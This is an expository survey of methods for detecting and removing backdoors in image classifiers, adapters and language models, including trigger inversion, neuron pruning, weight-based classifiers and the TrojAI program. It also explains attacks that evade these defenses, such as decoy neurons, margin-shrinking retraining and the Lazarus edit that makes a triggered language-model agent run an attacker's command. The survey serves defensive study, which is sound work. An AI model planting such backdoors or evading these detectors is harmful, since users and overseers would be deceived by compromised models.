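A small pattern that works on almost every picture does not prove that anyone tampered with the network. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 networks downloaded from the internet and, as far as anyone knows, trained normally on clean data. They found 315 small triggers, at least one in every network, which they call natural backdoors. One patch covered 0.9% of the picture and made an ordinary ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures to a single wrong class. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a text classifier for film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

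Neural Cleanse found only 24 natural backdoors in the same networks, mostly because it does not cover the filters, blended images and other changes that Tao and colleagues also searched for. Subtle warping was the exception, as the best natural triggers of the WaNet type worked on only 31.5% of pictures on average on 20 CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 88.3% for patches.

The training data appears to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, then tried them on other networks trained on the same data. Most of the triggers still succeeded on more than 70% of pictures. They suspect that the networks all learn the same superficial features from the dataset.

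Natural backdoors can cause a size test to raise false alarms or miss planted triggers. A clean network is flagged if one of its labels happens to have an unusually small trigger. If many labels have small triggers, the median falls and a planted trigger stands out less. Tao and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit natural and planted backdoors alike, so both deserve repair. Treating them alike is reasonable for someone deciding whether a classifier is safe to use, but it doesn't show whether the supplier is honest.

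### Working without clean pictures

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues) replaces the clean pictures with artificial ones. It first builds a substitute dataset covering every class by model inversion, which adjusts an input until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class. It then trains a single generator network that takes a label and random noise and outputs a trigger for that label. The training rewards triggers that succeed and penalizes large ones. Finally, *DeepInspect* compares the trigger sizes using an outlier test much like that of Neural Cleanse, again with a threshold of 2.

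The five backdoored networks in the main test scored between 3.15 and 6.91, and the clean ones all scored below 2. DeepInspect also found square triggers of every size tested on traffic signs, while Neural Cleanse missed those of 2 by 2, 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels. When one trigger made the network output one of several target digits at random, DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three or five target digits but not with seven, and Neural Cleanse missed it in all three cases.

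The comparison put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because the team gave it the artificial pictures instead of real ones. With real clean pictures, the two methods performed about equally well. DeepInspect is also faster on networks with many labels, because it uses one generator for all of them. It was slower than Neural Cleanse on digits and traffic signs, but 5.3 times as fast with 1,000 labels and 9.7 times as fast with 2,622.

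MM-BD, short for maximum-margin backdoor detection, doesn't reconstruct a trigger at all. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. Writing g_c(x) for the logit of class c on input x, MM-BD computes

r_c = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x) ],

the largest lead that class c can have over its nearest rival on any input whatsoever. The input can be meaningless noise, so the defender needs no pictures. The program starts from 30 random inputs, improves each by gradient ascent, and keeps the best result.

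The target class of a backdoor should have an unusually large r_c, because the trigger looks the same in every poisoned picture while real birds or trucks vary a great deal. The network overfits to the constant pattern. The MM-BD paper illustrates this with a linear classifier, where the logit of class c is w_c·x. Suppose that training gives every training picture the label it carries by a lead of at least τ. A clean picture x from class s then satisfies

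w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ.

The same picture with a trigger v added carries the target label t, so

w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities gives w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ. The trigger alone must raise the target class's score relative to the source class's by at least twice the margin that training guarantees for an ordinary image. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only an intuition for them.

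To judge whether the largest value r_max is an outlier, MM-BD fits a distribution H to the values of the other K − 1 classes and computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1).

It reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. The exponent accounts for the number of classes, unlike Neural Cleanse's fixed threshold.

The team compared the two methods on clean networks and on networks with a patch trigger. The patch was a single color for the GTSRB traffic signs and a standard pattern for the other datasets. Each cell in the table lists the Neural Cleanse figure first.

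| Dataset | Clean networks wrongly flagged | Backdoored networks caught | Average time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43% / 13% | 97% / 100% | 308 s / 27 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 47% / 0% | 93% / 100% | 800 s / 115 s |
| TinyImageNet | 70% / 0% | 80% / 90% | 11,227 s / 503 s |
| GTSRB | 33% / 10% | 20% / 87% | 413 s / 37 s |

Neural Cleanse had only ten clean pictures per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on the other datasets, whereas its original tests used the whole training set. But scarce data cannot be the only reason for the false alarms. The UNICORN tests also used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and ten pictures per class, yet Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged only 1 of 20 clean networks. Its false-positive rate evidently depends a lot on the settings or on how the clean networks were trained, and a user with a single suspect network has no easy way to check either.

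Because MM-BD assumes nothing about the trigger's form, it also detects some backdoors whose triggers Neural Cleanse cannot represent. It detected 10 of 10 networks with WaNet triggers and 8 of 10 with input-aware ones. It did poorly on 3D point clouds, where it missed 3 of 10 backdoored networks and flagged 2 of 10 clean ones. The team suspects that natural backdoors, which are common in that kind of data, caused these errors. Severe class imbalance in clean training data can also cause false alarms. MM-BD has no clean classes for comparison when every class is the target of some backdoor.

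An attacker who knows about MM-BD and controls the training can evade it. In the team's test, retraining a backdoored network to shrink the margin of the target class and enlarge the others raised p to 0.34, far above the cutoff, while the trigger still worked 96% of the time. One pass over the data took almost 11 hours this way, compared with 35 minutes for a full ordinary training run. The team presents the extra time as an obstacle, but it would hardly deter a serious attacker.

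Gradient ascent also needs inputs that can vary smoothly, as pixel values do. Text consists of discrete tokens, so *CSO-LLM* (2026) adapts the margin test to language models by searching over tokens instead. It also penalizes features that naturally belong to the suspected class.

### A wider space of triggers

UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applies them after transforming the picture:

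x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ).

The function φ maps the picture into another representation, and φ⁻¹ maps it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. With a suitable φ, a small mask can represent a filter or a slight warp that changes every pixel. The defender doesn't know the right φ, so the search trains two neural networks to serve as φ and φ⁻¹ while it optimizes m and Δ.

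A search this flexible could easily find changes that fool the network but are unrelated to a planted backdoor. UNICORN therefore limits the mask to about 10% of the transformed space and requires the altered picture to still look like the original. The search must also find a group of activations, about a tenth of those in a late layer, that produce the target label whatever values the others take.

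That last restriction comes from an experiment on a backdoored CIFAR-10 network. UNICORN kept the activations that respond to the trigger and replaced the others with activations from random clean pictures, and the network still gave the target label 95.32% of the time. On one architecture, reconstructed triggers succeeded on 94.25% of pictures with the restriction and 64.56% without it.

Across eight attacks and nine architectures, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers had an average success rate of 95.60%. To turn the search into a detector, the team flagged a network if the trigger for any label succeeded on more than 90% of pictures. On the 20 backdoored networks per attack that Neural Cleanse had also faced, the results were:

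| Trigger | Caught by Neural Cleanse | Caught by UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Photo filter | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| WaNet warping | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Each method wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean networks. UNICORN still needs about ten clean pictures per class and takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

The low false-positive rate is surprising, because Tao and colleagues found natural patches that worked on more than 90% of pictures in many clean CIFAR-10 networks, including a ResNet-18. UNICORN's restrictions may rule out most of these patches, but 20 clean networks of one architecture are too few to establish that. In this test, the wider search did not improve results for patch triggers, which Neural Cleanse already handles. The simpler mask-and-pattern formula remains in use. *InverTune* (2025) applies it to models that match pictures with text, and reports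 that it can also reconstruct triggers spread across the whole picture.

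## Stimulating and pruning neurons

Trigger inversion searches possible inputs. Other methods examine individual neurons, on the premise that a backdoor depends on a few neurons that clean inputs hardly activate. Gu and colleagues had already found such neurons in the *BadNets* networks, where some stayed near zero on clean pictures and became active when the trigger appeared.

In the networks they used to test Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons of the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger changed their activation. The trigger still worked when they kept the top 1% and set the rest to zero. Removing the backdoor meant switching off far more neurons. In the traffic-sign network, they had to switch off about 30% of the layer before the attack success rate fell to nearly zero, which lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5 percentage points. Their explanation is that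 lower-ranked neurons can also set off the backdoor when the top ones are gone. This redundancy helps a detector that needs to find only one of these neurons, but it makes repair harder.

### Driving one neuron at a time

The detector in Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, looks for a single neuron that can set off the backdoor by itself. ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the medical technique of applying a current to brain tissue and watching the response. It needs the network and one clean picture per label:

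1. Run a clean picture through the network and record the activations of one layer.
2. Pick a neuron in that layer and move its activation through a range of values while all the others stay at their recorded values. For each value, compute the rest of the network and note the score of every label.
3. For each label, subtract its original score from the highest score it reached. Repeat this with the pictures of all other labels and keep the smallest result, because a trigger should work on every picture.
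4. Rank the neurons by the gap between the label they raise most and the label they raise second most, and keep the top ten.
5. For each of these ten, search for a small input pattern that strongly activates the neuron and changes the rest of its layer as little as possible.
6. Stamp the pattern on clean pictures that the search did not use, and count how many switch to the suspected label.

In symbols, let Zₜ(v; x) be the score of label t on picture x when the neuron's activation is v, and let v₀ be its original activation. Step 3 computes

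Lₜ = min over x of [ max over v of Zₜ(v; x) − Zₜ(v₀; x) ],

and step 4 ranks the neurons by the largest Lₜ minus the second largest. The paper illustrates this with a network that tells airplanes from cars. On a clean picture, one neuron has an activation of 20 and the score for "car" is 0.1. When the activation reaches about 70, the score jumps to 1.2.

Step 4 uses the gap to remove neurons that respond to ordinary features. In one CIFAR-10 network, an ordinary neuron raised the output for label 0 about as much as the backdoor neuron did, but it also raised the output for label 7, probably because the two classes share a feature. Step 5 removes other ordinary neurons. These tend to respond to the same parts of a picture, so it is usually impossible to find a pattern that activates one without the others.

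Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, covering six datasets and seven architectures. The triggers were patches, photo filters and faint changes to the whole picture. In every group of backdoored networks the team trained, the reconstructed triggers worked on at least 90% of the held-out pictures, and usually on all of them. The lowest rate among all the backdoored networks was 77%, for a traffic-sign detector from the *BadNets* work. Triggers reconstructed from clean networks worked on at most 80% of pictures for CIFAR-10 and 65% for the other datasets.

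According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the released ABS code reports a backdoor when this success rate is above 88%. A single cutoff evidently does not suit every task, since this one would miss the traffic-sign detector even though a clean detector for the same task scored only 5%.

The paper also claims a large advantage for ABS over Neural Cleanse. For patches and faint changes in the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks that the team trained itself, it lists a "detection accuracy" of 98 to 100% for ABS, compared with 60 to 78% for Neural Cleanse with the full training set and 7 to 33% with one picture per label. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because the Neural Cleanse figures are the share of backdoored networks it caught, while the ABS figures are the average success rate of its reconstructed triggers.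 Most of the triggers also covered about 6% of the picture, roughly the size at which Neural Cleanse began to fail in the team's tests. ABS does need less data and is faster when there are many labels. It scanned a face recognizer with 2,622 labels in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

Natural backdoors also complicate detection by neuron stimulation. In some clean CIFAR-10 networks, ABS found a pattern resembling antlers that turned most pictures into "deer". Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 downloaded classifiers of unknown history. For one age classifier, the reconstructed pattern put 88% of test pictures in the 25 to 32 group, while the other 14 age classifiers scored between 11% and 57%. They considered it suspicious "or at least faulty", but the scan could not distinguish a planted backdoor from a fault. The 15 gender classifiers scored between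 55% and 86%, but a high score was weak evidence of a backdoor because they have only two labels.

### Removing neurons that clean inputs leave idle

Pruning a neuron means fixing its output at zero. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) used the premise about dormant neurons to repair networks. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, computes the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and prunes the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The first neurons pruned are inactive on all inputs. The next ones respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so pruning them lowers the attack success rate. The defender stops when accuracy on clean inputs begins to fall.

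The researchers tried this on three backdoored networks: a face recognizer that identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, a spoken-digit recognizer with a noise pattern as its trigger, and a traffic-sign detector that misread signs with a sticky note on them. The backdoors stopped working well only after between 68% and 82% of the layer had been pruned. Pruning until accuracy had fallen by 4% reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

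They then designed an attack against their own defense. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its idle neurons, and trains the remaining network on poisoned data, which forces the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. The attacker then restores the pruned neurons as decoys, lowering their biases so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only the decoys. In the face recognizer, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean pictures dropped below 23%.

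Fine-tuning on clean data works better against this attack, because it changes the neurons that clean inputs activate. It works poorly against an ordinary backdoor for the same reason, since a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input receives no gradient and keeps its weights. The researchers therefore combined the two methods, pruning first and then fine-tuning:

| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
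|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary backdoor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attack with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary backdoor | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, attack with decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attack with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The figures are attack success rates. The traffic-sign results look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

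Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tried nearly the opposite rule, pruning neurons with very high peak activations. On a traffic-sign network, this lowered the attack's success rate only from 81.6% to 48.4% and reduced accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

### Neurons that are easy to set off

A neuron can be inactive because it is useless or because it responds only to a trigger, and average activation does not distinguish the two. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that a small change in the weights can activate. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε, and search for the values that most reduce accuracy on clean images. In their comparison, the two backdoored networks always made more errors than the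 clean one at the same ε. The backdoored networks assigned most of the images they misclassified to the target label, although none contained a trigger.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to choose what to remove. Each neuron gets a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and the program minimizes

α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b),

where L is the classification error on clean pictures. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second lowers the masks of neurons that make the network fragile. The defender then prunes every neuron whose mask ends up below 0.2.

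With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP cut the success rates of five of six attacks from 93 to 100% to less than 1%, and that of the sixth to 4%. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. ANP typically removed about 5% of the network's 4,810 neurons, but the choice of neurons matters more than the number. When Wu and Wang searched harder for damaging changes, using ten steps instead of one at the same ε, ANP removed 296 neurons instead of 233, yet one attack's success rate was 31% instead of 0.5%. Too many ordinary neurons had become sensitive for ANP to pick out the backdoor neurons.

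### A score from stored statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch normalization, a step that rescales each neuron's values using a mean and a variance stored during training. If the training data included triggered pictures, the stored numbers describe a mixture of clean and triggered inputs. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, compare them with the mean and variance that the same neuron has on a few clean pictures. The comparison uses values from before the nonlinear function, called pre-activations, and treats both distributions as normal. With μ and σ for the clean pictures and μ_B and σ_B for the stored statistics, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

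D = ln(σ_B/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_B)²)/(2σ_B²) − ½.

Suppose that a neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, that the trigger moves the mean to 6, and that 10% of the training pictures contained the trigger. The stored mean is then 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the stored variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24. The score is

D = ln(2.06) + (1 + 0.36)/8.48 − 0.5 ≈ 0.38.

A neuron that ignores the trigger would score 0 with perfect measurements, and slightly more with a small sample. The method prunes a neuron if its score is more than u standard deviations above the average for its layer, with u = 3 on CIFAR-10. If the layer has 64 neurons and the other 63 all score 0.01, the average is 0.016 and the standard deviation is 0.046. The cutoff is then 0.016 + 3 × 0.046 ≈ 0.15, so the method prunes the backdoor neuron. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the same neuron would score only 0.022,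 which is much harder to distinguish from measurement noise.

Zheng and colleagues found that ten clean pictures were enough to remove three of the backdoors they tested, and the calculation takes less than a second. They offer another score, based on the entropy of each neuron's pre-activations, for defenders who have the poisoned training data. A backdoor neuron's pre-activations form two separate peaks, one for clean pictures and one for triggered pictures, so their entropy is lower than that of a single normal distribution with the same variance.

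The comparison with stored statistics assumes that the backdoor came from poisoned training. The team did not test it on backdoors that an attacker wrote into the weights. Most language models do not use batch normalization, so they have no such statistics to check.

### A score from the weights alone

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to remove backdoors without using any pictures. A channel is a convolutional network's equivalent of a neuron, a single filter applied across the whole picture. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. A channel that detects a small trigger should have a high constant, because a few pixels must change its output a lot.

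The exact constant is hard to compute, but multiplying the norms of the weights gives an upper bound. For channel k in layer l, the bound is

‖w_k‖ · σ(W⁽¹⁾) · σ(W⁽²⁾) · … · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾),

where w_k holds the channel's own weights and σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer, the most it can stretch any input. All channels in a layer share the factors from the earlier layers, so the program only has to compare their own weights. It arranges these as a matrix, computes the spectral norm, and prunes every channel that is more than u standard deviations above its layer's average.

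Zheng and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how much a known trigger changed each channel of a backdoored network. The channels that changed most tended to have unusually high bounds. On average, pruning cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.5% to 1.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Accuracy fell by about 1 point or less. The calculation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

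The best u varies between architectures. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but that value did not work for the others. The team generally recommends 3 to 4, although it used 5 on Tiny ImageNet. A defender without the trigger cannot check whether a given value has worked.

The two papers by this team used largely the same attacks on CIFAR-10, which allows a rough comparison of attack success rates after each repair:

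| Method | Clean pictures used | BadNets, one target label | BadNets, each label moved to the next | WaNet warping | Input-aware triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | none | 100% | 93.9% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 500 | 3.0% | 66.8% | 1.0% | 16.1% |
| ANP | 500 | 3.5% | 86.2% | 0.5% | 10.6% |
| Stored statistics | 500 | 1.6% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Channel Lipschitz bound | none | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 9.9% |

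The last two methods are the team's own, which may have helped them. In Wu and Wang's tests, ANP did much better on an attack with many target labels, reducing the success rate of input-aware triggers of that kind to 0.9%. No method was best in every test. On Tiny ImageNet, the method based on stored statistics left a backdoor triggered by reflections with a 24% success rate, while ANP reduced it to 0.2%.

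### Why successful pruning does not detect a backdoor

The pruning experiments use networks with a known backdoor and trigger, so researchers can measure the attack success rate before and after pruning and learn which neurons were responsible for the backdoor behavior. In a small digit classifier, for example, Wu and Wang reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% by pruning just two neurons in the second layer. Pruning 150 neurons in a later layer left the rate at 4.4% and lowered accuracy to 92%.

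A user with a suspect network does not have the trigger, so they see only the effect on clean inputs. Removing neurons changes a clean network too, and each of these scores can pick out some of its neurons. If the scores of 4,810 neurons followed a normal distribution, about six would lie more than three standard deviations above the average by chance. When Wu and Wang perturbed the neurons of a clean network, it also lost accuracy and its errors favored one label, though less strongly than in the backdoored networks.

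Using such a score to detect backdoors would require knowing how high it gets in many clean networks of the same kind. The ABS tests included that comparison, but the pruning methods were tested on repairing networks. A user could still prune as a precaution, losing about a percentage point of accuracy, but would not learn whether the network had a backdoor.

### Backdoors without a few special neurons

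The decoy attack on pruning makes a backdoor share neurons with normal behavior, but this can also happen without any effort by the attacker. In Wang and colleagues' YouTube Face network, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons. When they pruned it, accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 81.4% by the time the attack success rate reached 1.6%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead removed the backdoor from this network and their three other poisoned ones, while lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points. How well clean and backdoor neurons separate can thus depend on the layer, so a defender may have to try several.

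ABS makes the stronger assumption that one neuron alone can raise the target label's score. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a backdoor that needs both a yellow triangle and a red square in the picture, so several neurons must be active together. The paper reports that this backdoor easily evades ABS. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that ABS cannot handle several triggers for the same label.

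In the ABS paper, Liu and colleagues trained networks to spread the backdoor more evenly or to keep activations similar with and without the trigger. This made individual neurons less conspicuous. ABS still detected all of these networks, but it had to reconstruct triggers for the top 40 neurons instead of the top ten. If a trigger has two required parts, stimulating any single neuron may not be enough to activate the backdoor. ABS can also stimulate neurons in groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size.

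Spreading a backdoor over more neurons also weakens the rules that prune outliers. Suppose the backdoor occupies a share p of a layer's neurons, which all have the same high score, and the rest all have the same low one. The high scores then lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the average. This is 7.9 for one neuron out of 64 but only 2.9 for seven, so a cutoff of three standard deviations would prune none of the seven. In this simple case, that cutoff fails once the backdoor occupies a tenth of the layer.

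*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek, 2025) found that common attacks designed to hide in the input or the activations still leave prominent backdoor neurons that pruning can remove. The paper also introduced an attack that spreads the backdoor through the whole network and resists pruning.

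## Reading the weights directly

Unlike pruning scores, several detectors compare a suspect network with clean ones. They learn from a set of other networks, some clean and some that researchers backdoored on purpose. Building this set takes a lot of computation, but checking a suspect afterwards requires only a few artificial inputs, or none if the detector works on the weights.

### Training a detector on other networks

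These detectors follow one recipe:

1. Train many networks and plant backdoors in some of them.
2. Convert each network into a list of numbers of fixed length, called its features.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the backdoored networks from the clean ones by their features.
4. Compute the same features for the suspect and run the classifier on them.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced a version named Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). Its population consists of shadow models, which the defender trains for the same task as the suspect. The features are the outputs that a network produces on a small set of queries x₁, …, x_k. If fᵢ is the i-th shadow model and bᵢ is 1 when it has a backdoor and 0 when it does not, training looks for the queries and the classifier M that minimize

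Σᵢ L( M(fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x_k)), bᵢ ),

where L is the classification error. The queries start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them together with M. They end up as inputs on which clean and backdoored networks tend to respond differently, whether or not they resemble real pictures.

The defender must choose which backdoors to plant in the shadow models without knowing which attack was used. MNTD draws them from a broad random mix of attacks, called the "jumbo distribution", and the paper reports that the classifier also detects attacks from outside the mix. A defender can avoid the choice by training the classifier only on clean networks and flagging any suspect network that differs from them. Bulut (2026) writes in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* that this approach works on some tasks and fails on others.

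In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) developed a similar test for image classifiers. They learned a few input patterns to feed to every network, and classified each one as clean or backdoored from its outputs. They tested this on thousands of networks with different architectures, covering handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Checking one network takes only a few forward passes, while Neural Cleanse needs a separate search for every label.

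Training the thousands of models this approach requires is feasible for small classifiers, but nobody would do it with large language models to check one download.

### Weights as features, and the TrojAI rounds

A classifier can also take the weights themselves as features, but the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the order of the weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 64 neurons can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. Two networks trained from different random starting points may therefore do the same thing with weights that don't match position by position. Statistics such as the largest weight or the singular values of a layer avoid this problem because they don't depend on the order.

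The TrojAI program gave these methods their largest test. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020 and expanded it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and backdoor removal. Its rounds moved from image classifiers to text classifiers, reinforcement learning and eventually large language models. The organizers supplied reference networks and tested competitors' detectors on hidden ones. Among the weight-based entries, one from the International Computer Science Institute used weight statistics, and one from SRI International trained a network to learn invariant features.

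The linear weight classifier mentioned earlier in connection with AUROC takes a simpler approach. It subtracts the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect and computes a weighted sum,

score = w·(θ − θ_ref) + b,

where θ and θ_ref are the two lists of weights, and w and b come from training on labeled clean and backdoored models. According to Bulut, it worked well across trojan detection benchmarks. Subtraction helps because networks fine-tuned from one ancestor largely keep its neuron order, so their weights can be compared position by position.

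The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes weight analysis as fast and most effective on small models with a reference set. It became much less effective as the program moved to large, complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Trigger inversion was slower but "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially once the models grew. The number of weights may partly explain the decline of weight analysis. A classifier trained on a few hundred networks with billions of weights each will find many differences between clean and backdoored networks that arise by chance, and these can easily hide a real one.

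Detectors also did not transfer well between domains. A technique that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and the teams had to adapt their methods substantially even when the general idea stayed the same.

Bulut notes that in some rounds the clean models also had triggers in their inputs, but these triggers had no effect on the output. This makes the test harder and more realistic, because a detector cannot succeed just by detecting that a network has been exposed to an odd pattern.

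### Small adapters for large language models

The approach is more practical for LoRA adapters, a common way to distribute fine-tuned language models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base model's weight matrix W unchanged and adds a small update,

W′ = W + BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and r = 8, the adapter stores 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million. A defender can train hundreds of such adapters, and each one is already the difference from a known base model.

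*PEFTGuard* (2024) is a classifier trained on labeled clean and backdoored adapters. It uses the adapter's updates to the query and value matrices in each attention layer. In tests on adapters for Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was between 98.33% and 100%, and its AUROC was at least 0.996. The triggers included inserted sentences, particular sentence structures and writing styles. The adapters were trained on datasets for topic classification, film reviews and instruction following. In the instruction-following datasets, the trigger produced toxic answers.

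*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses a handful of statistics instead of the full updates. Most of them describe how an update's strength is distributed over its singular values σ₁, …, σ_r, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its r directions. One is the spectral entropy, usually defined as

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th direction in the total. An adapter with r = 8 and equal shares has an entropy of ln 8 ≈ 2.08. If one direction has 79% of the total and the other seven have 3% each, the entropy is 0.92. Backdoored adapters tended to have lower entropy, with more of the update concentrated in a few directions. One reason may be that a backdoor teaches the model a single narrow rule, while ordinary fine-tuning teaches many things at once.

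A version of this detector reached 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. The accuracy figure makes it look somewhat better than it is, because labeling every adapter clean would be 80% accurate on this set. The accuracy and false positive rate together imply that it missed at least about 7% of the poisoned adapters.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* uses an even simpler statistic, the standard deviation of update sizes across all parts of the model, with each size corrected for the dimensions of that part. This statistic separated the clean adapters from the poisoned ones perfectly, without running the model. However, it has to be calibrated for each base model, because a cutoff found on one may be useless on another.

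*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

The near-perfect figures deserve some suspicion because the PEFTGuard and Llama-3.2-3B tests each used a single base model. Bulut also points out that the clean models in such tests do ordinary tasks. As far as Bulut knows, none has a harmless rule that changes the output as narrowly as a backdoor does, such as always moving a company's code to its new internal domain. Real customers ask for changes like that, and a detector that responds to narrow updates might flag them. TRACE, which compares an update's weights with those of harmful and harmless updates, performed less well. It could detect trigger backdoors only when it had backdoored examples for comparison, and even then its average AUROC was 0.72.

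### Detecting a few rewritten neurons

A full checkpoint from an unknown source may come without a base model to subtract from it. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied detection without a base model in *Lazare, veni foras*, using backdoors they planted themselves. Their attack, Lazarus, rewrites fewer than ten neurons of a finished language model so that a trigger makes an AI agent issue a command the attacker chose.

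The edited neurons are in the last feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. A neuron there has three weight vectors. The gate vector g and the up vector u determine how strongly it responds to the residual stream h, and the down vector d is what it adds to the stream in proportion to that response:

a(h) = silu(g·h) × (u·h), and the neuron adds a(h)·d.

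The function silu is close to zero for large negative numbers and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged.

The team looked for five signs of tampering in these vectors. Their own mathematical analysis of the attack suggested three, which they measure on the neuron with the longest down vector in the layer:

- The gate and up vectors point in similar directions. The basic form of the attack sets them equal, while two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular.
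- The down vector points toward one particular token of the vocabulary, because the neuron's job is to make the model write that token.
- The down vector is unusually long, because its contribution has to outweigh everything else that influences the next token.

A language model that the team consulted, with information about the attack's code, suggested the other two. These features scan every neuron in the layer and keep the most extreme score. The first adds the logarithms of the lengths of the three vectors and checks how far the sum lies from the layer's median. The second, called rank agreement, ranks the N neurons by each length separately and computes

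Σ [ log N − log min(r, N + 1 − r) ],

where r is the neuron's rank and the sum runs over the three rankings. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, one that comes first in all three rankings scores 28, and one in the middle of all three scores 2. A neuron at the bottom of every ranking also scores 28, so the feature can pick up unusually short vectors as well as long ones.

The collection contained 103 unedited public checkpoints and 114 edited ones, 38 from each of three base models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The team fitted a logistic regression on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

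| Features | Edited checkpoints flagged (of 35) | Clean checkpoints flagged (of 31) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | 27 | 4 | 0.895 |
| Alignment with a token | 27 | 3 | 0.940 |
| Length of the down vector | 25 | 5 | 0.865 |
| These three together | 28 | 3 | 0.974 |
| Sum of the three log lengths | 29 | 14 | 0.762 |
| Rank agreement | 30 | 10 | 0.780 |
| These two together | 32 | 10 | 0.872 |
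| All five | 32 | 3 | 0.982 |

The combined detector flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. It uses three features from the team and two from an AI agent, so the paper's introduction is only partly right to credit it to the agent. The agent's two features alone flagged nearly a third of the clean checkpoints. Adding them to the team's three raised the number of edited checkpoints caught from 28 to 32 without causing more false alarms.

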